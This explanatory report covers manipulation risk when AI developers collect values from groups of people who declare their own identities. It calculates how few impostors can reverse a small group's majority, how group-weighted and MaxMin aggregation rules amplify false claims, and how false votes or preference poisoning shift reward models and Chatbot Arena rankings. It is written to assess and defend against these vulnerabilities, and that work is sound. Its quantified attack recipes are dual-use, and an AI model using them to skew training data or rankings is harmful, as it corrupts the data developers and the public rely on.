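# Self-declared identity and manipulation risk when AI developers gather values from groups of people

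## How AI developers collect values from groups, and where identity is taken on trust

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots, decide partly how their models should behave by asking people what they prefer. For years these people were mostly Western and English-speaking. Several developers and university groups now ask people of many nationalities, ethnic groups, religions and ages, and use the answers to train or evaluate models.

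Participants usually state for themselves which groups they belong to. A group membership that rests only on the participant's own statement is called a self-declared identity. A participant who falsely claims to belong to a group is an impostor, and their answers enter the data as that group's view. Researchers who later read the data see the same recorded membership whether the claim was true or false. How much this matters depends on what developers do with the answers.

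### How answers shape a model

Preference data record which AI responses or principles people favour. The most common record is a comparison, in which a participant reads a prompt and several candidate responses and picks the best one. Developers often use comparisons to train a reward model, a second model that predicts human choices. The reward model gives each response a score r. Under the usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, the probability that a person prefers response A to response B is 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))), so the probability is 50 per cent if the scores are equal and 88 per cent if A scores 2 higher. Once the reward model's predictions fit the recorded choices, the developer trains the language model to produce responses that score highly. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimisation, skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the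 comparisons.

Developers can also train models using written principles. In Constitutional AI, a method from the company Anthropic, a language model compares responses by following a list of instructions, and its judgments guide the training. The public can supply these instructions. For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) collected statements from Americans and reworded them as instructions, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

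Suppose a reward model is trained on all participants' preferences together, and 70 per cent of them prefer a secular reply to a religious one when a user writes about a bereavement. The best-fitting score gap is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, and a language model trained towards high scores will tend to give the secular reply to everyone. Pluralistic alignment means fitting AI behaviour to the values of many differing groups instead of a single average. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026), a project at Meta, lists several ways to attempt it: personalising a model to each user, adapting it to a community, combining preferences by voting-style rules, or matching the spread of opinion in a population. All of these need data in which people visibly differ, and adapting a model to a community also requires knowing who belongs to it.

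Group labels change results. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had 1,500 people rate responses from 21 language models. One model fell seven places in the ranking when the researchers counted only participants from Asia, and another rose seven places when they counted only participants from Africa.

### The steps of a collection

Most teams that collect values from groups pay a company to recruit participants. Kirk and colleagues used Prolific, a website where people register for paid studies, and Huang and colleagues used the survey firm PureSpectrum. Such samples are called opt-in samples because the participants signed themselves up, for instance through adverts or paid survey sites.

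Next, participants declare who they are. The PRISM survey covered age, gender, education, ethnicity, religion, country of birth and country of residence, among other things, with an option not to say. People described their ethnicity and religion in their own words, because Kirk and colleagues judged that no fixed list could cover how people identify across cultures. The researchers then sorted these descriptions into categories by hand, so a label such as "Black" or "Muslim" reflects both the participant's statement and a researcher's reading of it.

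Projects then collect participants' answers in different ways. In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), participants ranked four candidate responses to each prompt, explained their ranking and scored criteria for a good answer. Each person reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where the ideal answer is a matter of opinion. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) released the criteria from that study as a dataset. Participants had rated each criterion from −10 (avoid this) to +10 (do this) and could add their own. The American participants in Huang and colleagues' project instead voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one another's statements. They could submit a statement only after voting on 30, or on all of them if there were fewer than 30.

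An aggregation rule is the formula that turns many people's answers into one result. Huang and colleagues sorted participants into two opinion groups by their voting patterns, estimated the probability of agreement within each group, and multiplied the two probabilities. Under this rule, a statement that one group rejects scores low however much the other group likes it. Hitzig and colleagues average the ratings and give somewhat more weight to criteria that more people rated. The result also depends on whether the developer gives equal weight to each person or to each comparison. In Zhang and colleagues' dataset, the median participant completed 26 conversations and the busiest completed 249, so pooling all comparisons gives the busiest person more than nine times the median person's weight, even if everyone answers honestly.

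In the last step, training, developers can use participants' comparisons directly to train a reward model. OpenAI used a less direct method. Its researchers, partly with the help of an AI model, looked for places where participants disagreed with the Model Spec, the company's document on how its models should behave, and drafted changes. Internal reviewers adopted some, deferred others and set the rest aside. This review gives staff a chance to stop a strange proposal, but a reviewer who sees only the proposal cannot tell whether the people behind it were who they said they were.

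### Who took part, and what anyone checked

The two projects from 2024 handled identity in opposite ways. Huang and colleagues recruited 1,002 US adults to match the population on age, gender, income and geography, but could not match on race because PureSpectrum's tools did not track it. They collected no names and chose not to break the answers down by demographic group, partly for privacy and partly to avoid claiming that anyone "spoke for" a particular group. They identified their two opinion groups from the votes alone. A participant who lied about age or income could distort the make-up of the sample, but the project never treated that person's vote as the vote of an age or income group. This design also means that nobody can tell from the results whether, say, older or poorer participants objected to a principle.

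PRISM links every rating to a pseudonymous ID and a detailed personal profile, which makes it useful for pluralistic alignment but also makes the accuracy of those profiles important. Kirk and colleagues set up separate studies for 33 countries and found that some participants reported living in, or having been born in, countries that had no study. They gave outdated or incorrect details on Prolific as one possible explanation and kept these participants in the sample. That is reasonable for a research dataset, since people move and forget to update their accounts. However, it shows how a project can end up with two conflicting statements from the same person and no third source to check them against.

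Most of the later projects are larger or cover more countries. One of them, *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026), from a team at Cornell University, used existing survey answers instead of recruiting people to state preferences. The answers came from the Integrated Values Survey, a set of national surveys with 156,658 respondents in 92 countries, and the team used language models to turn them into about 500,000 artificial comparisons.

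| Project | People | Recruiter | Group attributes | Checks in the published account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, also the source of the CoVal criteria | about 1,000 in 19 countries | not named | country, age, gender, race, education, AI use | ability to read English; no identity check |
| Zhang and colleagues, opinion survey | 15,000 in five countries | YouGov, a polling company | age, gender, race (US only), education, region | none |
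| Zhang and colleagues, paid annotators | 3,603 in the same five countries | an unnamed data-labelling vendor | age, gender, ethnicity, education, political orientation | native language (outside India), attention tests, audits of written reasons |
| Agarwal and colleagues | 2,000 past survey respondents, 100 in each of 20 countries | the original national survey teams | country, sex, age, education | trained interviewers, face to face; consistency checks |

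Meta collected preferences from two separate groups. YouGov recruited the first group, 15,000 people who each chose among four responses to each of 20 everyday prompts, and their answers show how much people within each country differ. The second group, 3,603 paid annotators living in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, produced the training data, which was published as Community Alignment and contains 233,319 comparisons.

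These annotators went through the most thorough quality control that any of the current projects describes. During a training phase, 9.4 per cent of tasks were attention tests, in which only one of the candidate responses was relevant to the prompt. Annotators who failed twice were removed. Annotators also explained their choices in writing, and auditors graded a sample of more than 1,000 conversations. The vendor could move a batch of 500 annotators into the main phase only after the batch had passed 85 per cent of its attention tests and 85 per cent of its graded explanations had reached medium quality or better. Zhang and colleagues removed more than 350 people in total. They also confirmed that annotators outside India were native speakers of their country's language, and assigned Indian annotators to Hindi or English by proficiency. They describe no check on age, gender or ethnicity.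 Part of the reason may be that a recruiter can test language in a short conversation, while no comparable test exists for ethnicity or religion.

The categories were sometimes rough. Where official figures on ethnicity were scarce, Zhang and colleagues used substitutes: immigrant or non-immigrant in France, Italian or foreign national in Italy, and Indo-Aryan or Dravidian in India. Nearly a fifth of the American annotators preferred not to state an ethnicity. With categories like these, even an honest person may not know which one to choose, and a checker would have trouble calling the answer false.

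OpenAI does not say who recruited its participants or how anyone confirmed their country, race or age. Hitzig and colleagues add a cleaning step to the same study, but it checks what participants wrote, not who they were. Language-model classifiers deleted entries such as "+1" or "I like this", along with criteria that contradicted themselves or were barely relevant to the prompt. A well-written criterion from someone who had lied about their country would pass. The cleaning left 986 prompts and around 15,000 criteria, averaging about 17 participants per prompt. For a follow-up test of the criteria, 685 of the original participants returned and 297 new ones from 31 countries joined, and again the account names no recruiter and describes no identity check.

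PLURAL has the most reliable identity information, because an interviewer met each respondent in person. This would have made it hard for one person to answer as fifty, or to pass for someone of a very different age. Its main weakness is that respondents answered questions about matters such as work, family and the qualities children should have, years before anyone thought of using their replies to train chatbots. Zhang and colleagues argue that it is unclear how such general attitudes translate into preferences between AI responses. In their own survey, two value scales that separate countries well in social science did not separate them on everyday chatbot prompts, although people within each country differed a great deal. Another weakness is that a language model invented the scenario and both responses in every comparison.

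Agarwal and colleagues relied on self-declared identity again when they tested their models. They hired 176 evaluators in India, Brazil and Japan through Prolific, gave them attention checks, and asked which of two responses was more typical of their country's values. They could not do the same in Malaysia or Zimbabwe because Prolific had too few participants there. This problem is common with opt-in recruitment, since the groups whose views developers most lack often have few members on the sites where developers recruit.

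### Representative by quota, or drawn at random

Several of these projects call their samples representative, usually in the limited sense that the samples match the population on a few attributes. If 12 per cent of a country's adults are over 70, recruiters admit volunteers until 12 per cent of the sample is over 70. These quotas don't correct for differences between the people over 70 who join online survey sites and those who never would.

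Community Alignment shows that a sample balanced on some attributes can be skewed on others. Zhang and colleagues selected a subset of 2,215 annotators balanced on age, gender and ethnicity to within ten percentage points of their targets. Among the subset's American annotators, 41 per cent had at least some graduate education and only 9 per cent had stopped at secondary school or earlier. The team could not balance education as they had wanted, partly because every annotator needed some English so that the vendor could audit the explanations. They call only the YouGov survey, which also matched on education and region, "representative", and they warn readers not to treat the balanced subset as fully representative. PLURAL's 100 respondents per country closely match the national distribution of sex, age and education, but may not match that of religion or ethnicity.

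In a probability sample, researchers draw participants at random from a list that covers the population, such as postal addresses, so that every person on the list has a known chance of selection. The researchers also contact participants first, so people who want to influence the project cannot sign themselves up, as they could for an opt-in project.

Another weakness of quotas is that recruiters fill them based on what people say about their identity. Meeting a quota for a minority shows only that the right share of participants claimed to belong to it, and undetected impostors make the quota look better filled than it is.

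### Four problems and two motives

Discussions of fake participants often conflate several problems that need different remedies. One is the sybil attack, in which one person or organisation takes part through many accounts that look like separate people. This inflates the number of participants, but every claim of group membership may still be true. If a Kenyan opens thirty accounts and states their real nationality on each, a check of nationality alone would approve all thirty.

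Proving that each participant is a distinct human being does not prevent a person with only one account from falsely claiming to belong to a group. Small groups are the most vulnerable to this. Of the 703 Brazilian annotators in Community Alignment, 0.3 per cent, or two people, identified as Indigenous. If one of them were an impostor, that person would have supplied half of the group's answers.

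Automated respondents are programs, today most likely language models, that fill in the answers. Sometimes no person is involved, and sometimes a real member of the group holds the account but pastes in a model's output instead of giving their own opinion. Kirk and colleagues discouraged participants from using language models to write their responses, and Zhang and colleagues removed annotators whom they suspected of it. In preference data, this kind of cheating may also bias the results in a consistent direction. Zhang and colleagues found that 21 leading models, answering in English, leaned almost uniformly towards secular values and individual self-expression, and that their responses fitted only 41 per cent of the human preferences in the survey. If models choose between responses in the way they write them, automated answers would shift every group's results towards those values, and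 the data would understate how much the groups differ.

Real members of a group, with one account each, can collude by agreeing to vote differently than they would alone in order to gain influence. Even the strictest identity check would admit them, because none of them is using a false identity. Collusion is also hard to tell from honest agreement, since members of one congregation may give similar answers simply because they share beliefs.

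People do these things for two different reasons. The first is money. A bogus respondent is a survey-taker who makes no effort to answer truthfully, usually to collect the payment. Kirk and colleagues paid £9 an hour for a task that took 70 minutes on average, and the vendor in Zhang and colleagues' project paid between $28 and $90 an hour. Someone who wants only the fee will try to qualify, finish quickly and avoid notice, and will claim to belong to whichever group the researchers seem to be looking for. Ordinary features of a careful project can add to the temptation. Zhang and colleagues ran a second wave of recruitment aimed at groups that the first had missed, which opened paid places for people who said they belonged to those groups. The vendor also set pay by country and education level, so an annotator may have had a financial reason to overstate their education.

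The other motive is influence over the model. A government, campaign group or company might want chatbots to treat a subject in a particular way. Unlike bogus respondents, the people working for it would read each prompt, pass the attention tests and write thoughtful explanations, because their answers count only if they are kept when the data is cleaned. Their errors would all push the results in the same direction, whereas careless respondents' errors follow no shared aim. They would also need little money, since the project pays them to take part.

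Most of the checks in these projects suit the first motive. The 350 removals from Community Alignment provide good evidence that some paid annotators were careless or cut corners, but very little evidence about whether anyone tried to steer the results. OpenAI doesn't report any attempt to steer its study or describe a check that would have revealed one.

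## How a false group claim changes the result

A rate of false claims that would be harmless in a large group can leave a small group with more impostors than members. This happens because impostors come from outside the group, and a smaller group has more outsiders per member.

### The share of impostors in a declared group

Let p be the group's true share of the sample, and f the proportion of everyone else who falsely claim to belong to it. A sample of N people then contains pN real members and f(1 − p)N impostors. If all the real members declare their membership, impostors make up this share of the declared group:

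f(1 − p) / (f(1 − p) + p)

Suppose 1,000 people take part and f is 3 per cent. A group with a true share of 2 per cent has 20 real members. The other 980 participants include about 29 impostors, who make up about 60 per cent of the declared group. A group with a true share of 50 per cent has 500 real members and 15 impostors, so 3 per cent of its declared members are impostors. The table gives the impostor share for other values.

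| Group's true share of the sample | f = 0.1% | f = 1% | f = 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 17% | 67% | 86% |
| 2% | 5% | 33% | 60% |
| 10% | 1% | 8% | 21% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 1% | 3% |

As a rule of thumb for small groups, most declared members are impostors once the rate of false claims passes the group's true share.

A larger sample does not help, because N does not appear in the formula. Recruiting ten times as many participants also brings in ten times as many impostors, so the margin of error shrinks but the estimate is still wrong. Reserving the same number of places for every group does not help either. To find 100 members of the 2 per cent group, a recruiter has to screen a large pool, and with f at 3 per cent, about 60 of the first 100 people to claim membership would be impostors.

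The value of f applies to one group. If 3 per cent of participants lie about their religion but spread their claims evenly over six religions, each religion receives false claims from only about half a per cent of participants. In practice, false answers probably cluster. Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, found that bogus respondents in online opt-in samples tended to say they had voted for the winner of the 2024 presidential election. Real members may also choose not to disclose their membership, and if half of the 20 members in the example did so, the impostor share would rise from 60 to 75 per cent.

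### The group's measured opinion

Impostors distort a group's measured opinion only if they answer differently from its real members. If m is the level of support among real members, q is the level among impostors, and s is the share of the group's respondents who are impostors, the group's measured support is (1 − s)m + sq.

Suppose 80 per cent of the 2 per cent group support a principle, against 20 per cent of everyone else, and f is again 3 per cent. If the impostors answer the question about the principle honestly, the group's measured support would fall from 80 to 44 per cent. If they click at random, it would fall to 62 per cent, and if they all vote against the principle, it would fall to 32 per cent. In a group that makes up half the sample, measured support would fall only to 78 per cent even if every impostor voted against the principle.

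The impostors who answer honestly still distort the result, which is easy to overlook because they aren't trying to steer it. The true gap between the group and everyone else is 60 points, but the measured gap is only 24. A developer might reasonably conclude that the group hardly needs separate treatment.

If a group has n real members and a share m of them support a principle, more than n(2m − 1) impostors voting against it will reverse the majority. In a group of 20 with 80 per cent in favour, 16 members support the principle and 4 oppose it, so 13 impostors produce a majority of 17 to 16 against. Those 13 people are 1.3 per cent of a sample of 1,000. Reversing the same 80 per cent majority in a group of 500 would take 301 impostors.

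A reversed majority also changes what a model learns. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, 80 per cent support corresponds to a score gap of ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39, in favour of the principle. Adding the 13 impostors changes the gap to ln(16/17), or about −0.06. A model trained on that group's data would shift slightly towards the position that four out of five real members reject.

### Non-citizen voters in an American survey

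Political scientists have argued for more than a decade over whether people who ticked the wrong citizenship box by mistake distorted an estimate of non-citizen voting. The estimate came from the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, a very large internet survey of Americans. In *Do non-citizens vote in U.S. elections?*, Richman, Chattha and Earnest (2014) examined the 339 people, out of 32,800 in the 2008 survey, who said they were not citizens. Of these, 38 either said they had voted or matched an official voting record, but only 5 did both. After adjusting for people who misreported whether they had voted, the researchers put the voting rate at 6.4 per cent, equivalent to 21 of the 339. Applied to all adult non-citizens in the United States, that rate implied 1.2 million votes, nearly all of them illegal.

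Ansolabehere and Schaffner, who helped run the survey, and Luks, of YouGov, replied in *The Perils of Cherry Picking Low Frequency Events in Large Sample Surveys*. They imagined a survey of 19,500 citizens and 500 non-citizens in which 0.1 per cent of the citizens wrongly say they are non-citizens. About 19 citizens are then counted as non-citizens. If 70 per cent of citizens vote, about 13 of the 519 apparent non-citizens will have voted, or 2.5 per cent, even if no real non-citizen did.

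Ansolabehere and colleagues took the 0.1 per cent error rate from the survey itself, which had questioned some people in both 2010 and 2012. Of those who called themselves citizens in 2010, 0.1 per cent called themselves non-citizens in 2012. Eighty-five people said both times that they were not citizens, and none of them had a record of voting in 2010. The researchers concluded that the likely rate of non-citizen voting was zero. Good Authority's *Methodological challenges affect study of non citizens voting* uses the same two rounds of answers to make a similar point. In 2012, 17 people said that they were non-citizens and had voted, but 7 of them had described themselves as citizens in 2010.

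Richman, Earnest and Chattha (2017), in *A Valid Analysis of a Small Subsample*, replied that 85 people were too few to show a rate of zero. If 1.3 per cent of non-citizens voted, a sample of that size would still contain no voters 32 per cent of the time. They also found that only 7.1 per cent of the people who had changed their answer about citizenship had voted, when around 70 per cent should have if nearly all of them were citizens who had answered wrongly by mistake. The researchers suggested that many of these people were non-citizens who had at some point falsely claimed to be citizens.

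The second objection is weaker than it looks, because the 7.1 per cent includes people who changed from non-citizen to citizen and may have been naturalised between the two surveys. Still, of the 20 people who changed from citizen to non-citizen, only 3 had voted. An error rate of 0.1 per cent would have put about 32 citizens among the 339 in 2008. If 70 per cent of them voted, they would account for all 21 of the estimated voters, but if only 15 per cent did, they would account for about 5. The survey therefore cannot support a figure of 1.2 million or establish that the true figure was zero. Official reviews suggest the number is very low. *Despite grand claims, a new report shows noncitizen voting hasn't materialized* (Parks, 2025) reports that Michigan found 16 credible cases among the 5.7 million votes cast there in 2024.

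Checking people against official records does not remove the problem, because a false match has the same effect as a false answer. The Census Bureau's *Noncitizen Voting in the 2020 Election, A Beginning Analysis* (August 2026) compared a commercial list of voters with federal records and counted over 24,000 apparent non-citizens and 128 million confirmed citizens. Richer (2026), in *The Census Bureau’s Unorthodox Foray Into Voter Roll Investigations*, notes that the apparent non-citizens make up 0.019 per cent of the records. Most of the false-match rates in a paper the bureau cites are higher than that, so matching errors could account for the whole figure. Richer had seen a similar case in Maricopa County, Arizona, where a private firm flagged 34,278 voter registrations as problematic. County staff reviewed each one and agreed on 37.

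### What one false claim gains under different rules

The aggregation rule determines how much weight an impostor's answer carries. In a hypothetical sample, 882 of the 980 people in a large group (90 per cent) agree with a statement, as do 16 of the 20 people in a small group (80 per cent). One more person, who does not belong to the small group, joins and disagrees. The table shows how many percentage points the result falls if this person is counted in the large group and if they are counted in the small one.

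| Rule | Result before | Fall if counted in the large group | Fall if counted in the small group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average of all votes | 89.8 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Equal weight per group | 85.0 | 0.05 | 1.9 |
| Lowest approval in any group | 80.0 | 0 | 3.8 |
| Product of approval across groups (Polis formula) | 69.5 | 0.07 | 3.0 |

Under a simple average, the person gains nothing by lying about which group they belong to. Where the lowest approval decides the result, the lie gives them influence they would not otherwise have. Under the remaining rules, it multiplies their influence by about 40.

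Equal weight per group means that each member of a group of n people, in a project with G groups, has a weight of 1/(Gn), so members of smaller groups count for more. The rule is designed this way to stop large groups from outweighing small ones, but it also gives anyone who joins a group on a false claim the same weight as its real members.

Developers have good reason to avoid a simple average. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) trained a single reward model on the preferences of two groups of annotators simulated with GPT-4. When the groups were equal in size, the model correctly predicted the second group's choices 70 per cent of the time. When the first group was ten times as large, accuracy for the second fell to 42 per cent, worse than guessing, while accuracy for the first rose to 72 per cent.

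MaxMin-RLHF tries to serve whichever group is worst off. The developer trains a separate reward model for each group. At every training step, an algorithm finds which group's reward model gives the language model's responses the lowest average score, and adjusts the language model to raise that score. In a test on one pair of simulated groups, the trained model beat the untrained model in 57.5 per cent of comparisons by one group's standards and 60 per cent by the other's. A model trained on a single reward model with a 10-to-1 imbalance between the groups won 55 and 45 per cent. *MPO* (2025), which proposes an alternative, lists MaxMin-RLHF as one of two commonly used approaches to diverse preferences and notes that both have practical limitations.

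If the small group is the worst off, its reward model alone sets the direction of training at that step. A safeguard meant to protect the group could then let 13 impostors among its 20 members override it. If another group is worse off, the impostors have no effect at that step, but they can lower their adopted group's score by asking for something the model does not do, until that group becomes the worst off.

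This danger depends on how the developer forms the groups. Chakraborty and colleagues can use ready-made reward models for known groups, and those groups would normally be based on declared identities. But they note that developers seldom have such models, so their main method ignores declarations. An algorithm starts with a few reward models, assigns each person to the one that best predicts that person's choices, retrains each model on the people assigned to it, and repeats. In their simulation with 60 training users, it had sorted everyone correctly after four rounds. Lying about ethnicity has no effect on this version, but people can still get into the group they want to influence by making choices that don't reflect their real preferences.

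Platforms for public deliberation differ in the same way. *The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) compares two that look for statements accepted by people with opposing views. Remesh scores a statement by its approval in the group that approves least, and organisers usually fix the groups in advance, for instance as Israelis and Palestinians. A false declaration can therefore have the full effect shown in the third row of the table. Polis, whose formula Huang and colleagues used for their public constitution, sorts people into groups by their votes. The software fills in missing votes with estimates, places each person on a two-dimensional map based on their votes, and groups people who are close together.

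The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* explains how Polis estimates each group's probability of agreeing with a statement before multiplying these probabilities together. Polis divides the group's number of "agree" votes plus 1 by its total number of votes plus 2, which gives one half when nobody has voted. In the example above, the large group's probability is 883/982 and the small group's is 17/22, so the product is 0.695. If thirteen more people vote against the statement as part of the small group, that group's probability drops to 17/35 and the product to 0.437.

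Polis groups people by how they vote, not by declared nationality or religion, so anyone who wants this effect there must vote like the small group on other statements. That takes more effort than ticking a box but doesn't require lying about identity. The Computational Democracy Project warns that scores can vary significantly with how the software forms the groups, so false votes can affect scores by changing both a group's approval and who is in it.

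Under both the product and the lowest-approval rule, one group's rejection is enough to keep a statement's score low, so blocking a statement is much easier than promoting one. Impostors could keep a principle out of a public constitution, but they could not add one that everyone else opposed. Giving each group equal weight lacks this protection, because unanimous approval from the small group would lift a statement's score to 55 per cent even if only 10 per cent of the large group agreed with it.

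### A criterion with a single rater

Under the published scoring rule for CoVal, participants can gain extra weight without claiming any group. OpenAI showed them six ready-made criteria per prompt, and participants also added their own. Hitzig and colleagues explain that participants did not see each other's added criteria, so each one has exactly one rater, its author.

CoVal-full, the larger version of the dataset, keeps both kinds. A response's score is the total points for the criteria it satisfies, divided by the highest total any response could reach. Each criterion is worth its mean rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion rated 10 by its author and by no one else is therefore worth 10 × 1 = 10 points. A criterion that 16 people rated 5 on average is also worth 10 points (5 × 2), as is one that 625 people rated 2 on average (2 × 5).

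The fourth root gives more weight to criteria with more raters, but the extra weight grows very slowly, and participants who write criteria have an incentive to rate their own highly. A participant who wanted to push one view could add a criterion to each of up to 20 prompts. The formula does not use nationality or religion, so a false group claim gives a participant no extra influence as long as the researchers score everyone together. However, Hitzig and colleagues suggest that results on contested prompts could be reported by subgroup. The study covers 19 countries but has only about 17 participants per prompt, or less than one per country on average, so a participant who claimed a false nationality could be the only person representing that country on a prompt.

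Several features limit the harm. OpenAI cleaned the written criteria before any scoring. The smaller version of the dataset, CoVal-core, merges repeated criteria and keeps at most four per prompt, with some human review. However, it selects them by average rating, and the published account includes no minimum number of raters. Most importantly, OpenAI offers the score as a diagnostic for comparing models. Hitzig and colleagues warn that training a model to maximise the score could encourage gaming and amplify harmful criteria.

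### From the participants to the trained model

A distorted dataset matters only if it changes the trained model. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested directly whether the make-up of the participants changes a model. The researchers recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific and asked each to rate five responses to gender-related prompts on five qualities, such as toxicity and emotional awareness, which produced 27,375 ratings. They then trained copies of seven language models on equal amounts of data from different groups and had another model, GPT-4o-mini, score the results. Its scores agreed with those of human experts 85 per cent of the time.

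Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 4.9 percentage points higher on emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives' ratings. On the same measure, models trained on White and Black participants' ratings differed by 4.6 points. Models trained on women's ratings produced responses that scored 3.5 points lower for toxicity than those trained on men's. In each comparison, the researchers replaced one group's data completely with another's. Impostors who answer like everyone else would replace only part of a group's data, so their effect should be smaller. If the effect is proportional to their share, a declared group with 60 per cent impostors would lose about 60 per cent of its distinctive influence on the model, which would be hard to notice in a single response. Deliberate manipulators could have a larger effect than the experiment found, because they could give more extreme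 answers than any honest group.

How Ali and colleagues handled disagreement among raters had a larger effect than whose ratings they used. Training on every rating reduced toxicity by 24.2 points compared with the untrained model, while training on the majority verdict for each response reduced it by 15.8. This supports keeping minority ratings, at least when the raters are honest. When a project keeps every rating, each false one has a small effect. Most false ratings would not change a majority verdict, but the study had only about three raters per response, so two people acting together could often decide the verdict.

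Other evidence confirms that results depend heavily on which raters a project keeps. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, studied PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually means training with a reward model built on human preferences.) When the researchers removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6 per cent of prompts. The more consistent half of the raters rated harm about 13 points higher on a 100-point scale than the less consistent half.

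These inconsistent raters were not necessarily dishonest. In PRISM, the typical participant gave noticeably different scores to more than half of the pairs of similar prompts they rated, and one person scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many people have no settled opinion on such questions and make one up when asked. They leave open whether removing inconsistent raters would improve a reward model. Impostors are harder to spot because ordinary participants also give the erratic answers that might otherwise expose a careless liar.

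People with a settled opinion may also have a reason to misstate it. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that most work on this kind of training assumes truthful answers, although the usual methods can reward people for misreporting. It cites research showing that these methods in effect combine preferences by the Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option one point for every option ranked below it. A voter can therefore help a favourite by ranking its strongest rival last, even if the voter considers that rival second best. An impostor in a small group could exaggerate in this way and also benefit from the extra weight that the group claim provides.

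It is less clear how many false preferences it takes to change a trained model. According to *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026), several experiments have shown that large models are vulnerable when someone adds false comparisons to the training data or reverses existing ones. But the paper also cites a theoretical analysis which concludes that misleading training on a fixed dataset may take many added comparisons. Both findings could be right, since changing how a model handles one narrow subject should take far fewer false comparisons than changing its behaviour in general. Both also concern the dataset as a whole. A model adapted to one small group learns from much less data, so the same number of false comparisons makes up a larger share.

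### How few votes move a public ranking

Researchers have better data on dishonest voting in public chatbot rankings, which companies watch closely and use in their advertising. On the best-known site, Chatbot Arena, visitors compare responses from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry formula. Visitors do not need to claim any identity, so studies of the site measure only the effect of dishonest votes.

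The estimates range from two votes to more than 20,000, mainly because they answer different questions:

| Study | What changed | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* | removal of 2 votes out of 57,477 | a different model takes first place |
| Vote-rigging research summarised in the same paper | a few hundred false votes added to 1.7 million | significant changes among the top models |
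| *Improving Your Model Ranking* | false votes only in comparisons involving one chosen model | over 10,000 visits to the voting page to gain one place near the bottom, over 20,000 near the top |
| *Leaderboard Hacking* | up to 10,000 false votes, about 10 per cent of the total | rises of up to 20 places |

The smallest number comes from *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025). The researchers searched the existing votes for the few whose removal would matter most, which an outsider adding votes cannot do. The number reflects a near tie between the top two places, so the ranking would have been fragile even if every vote had been honest.

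The least efficient way to manipulate a model's ranking is to vote only when that model appears. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) explains that with more than 190 models on the site, each appears in only about 1 per cent of comparisons, so this method wastes nearly every visit. Manipulators who also vote in other comparisons need far fewer visits.

*Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) reports that added votes could raise 42 per cent of the models by more than ten places and move eight into the top five. Models in second to fourth place were harder to move, partly because they had been in more comparisons, so each new vote had less effect. The same reasoning applies to rankings by group. Kirk and colleagues ranked models by the ratings of participants from Africa alone, which used only a fraction of PRISM's data, so it would have taken correspondingly fewer false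 participants to change the result.

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) estimates what an attack on the sites would require and examines how to make it harder. Researchers have proposed requiring visitors to log in, limiting how often each can vote, and looking for suspicious voting patterns. Logins and limits make it harder to cast thousands of votes, but they would do little to stop 13 people with one account each from joining a group of 20.

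## False respondents in online surveys and the tests that find them

The 3 per cent rate of false claims in the earlier examples was an assumption. The best evidence on real rates comes from opinion polling, where researchers have spent years looking for people who invent answers to get paid. Pollsters recruit from the same kinds of opt-in sites as AI developers, and they have tried most of the checks that a developer could buy or build.

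### A false alarm about Holocaust denial

In a widely reported result from December 2023, an online opt-in poll found that 20 per cent of Americans under 30 agreed with the statement "The Holocaust is a myth". Pew Research Center tried to replicate this by putting the question, with the same wording and format, to 5,140 adults on its American Trends Panel, a probability sample recruited by post from randomly chosen home addresses (*Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results*, 2024). Only 3 per cent of those under 30 agreed, the same share as in every other age group. The share of under-30s who wanted abortion to be illegal always, or in all but special circumstances, was 48 per cent in the opt-in poll and 23 per cent on Pew's panel.

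Pew attributes these gaps to bogus respondents who claimed to be under 30. This is an inference, because Pew could not examine the people in someone else's poll, but the numbers it requires are plausible. If 3 per cent of genuine young adults agreed with the statement, bogus respondents could have produced the 20 per cent figure by making up 18 per cent of the declared under-30s if they all agreed, or 36 per cent if only half did.

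An earlier experiment supports the explanation. In February 2022, Pew asked opt-in respondents whether they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine. Almost no Americans are, but 12 per cent of respondents who said they were under 30 claimed to be. So did 24 per cent of those who said they were Hispanic, compared with 2 per cent of those who did not.

Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, offers two reasons why insincere respondents so often claim to be young or Hispanic. First, researchers are keen to recruit both groups, so claiming to belong to one helps a person qualify for surveys. Second, the format of the questions may encourage these answers. Surveys often ask about Hispanic ethnicity with a yes/no question, and bogus respondents tend to answer yes to anything. That habit alone could explain much of the submarine result, since the same people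 would say yes to being Hispanic and to having a submarine licence. The format may also affect age, because the menu of birth years in Pew's latest questionnaire starts at 2006 and runs backwards, so anyone who picks the top entry is recorded as one of the youngest adults in the sample.

A developer can easily change the format of a question, but new wording will not stop people who lie to qualify.

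### Three screening methods on one sample

Mercer's study compares three ways of removing bogus respondents from the same survey. For that survey, Pew questioned 11,114 American adults in November 2024, shortly after the presidential election. They came through a firm called CloudResearch from Lucid Marketplace, an exchange that supplies respondents to survey companies.

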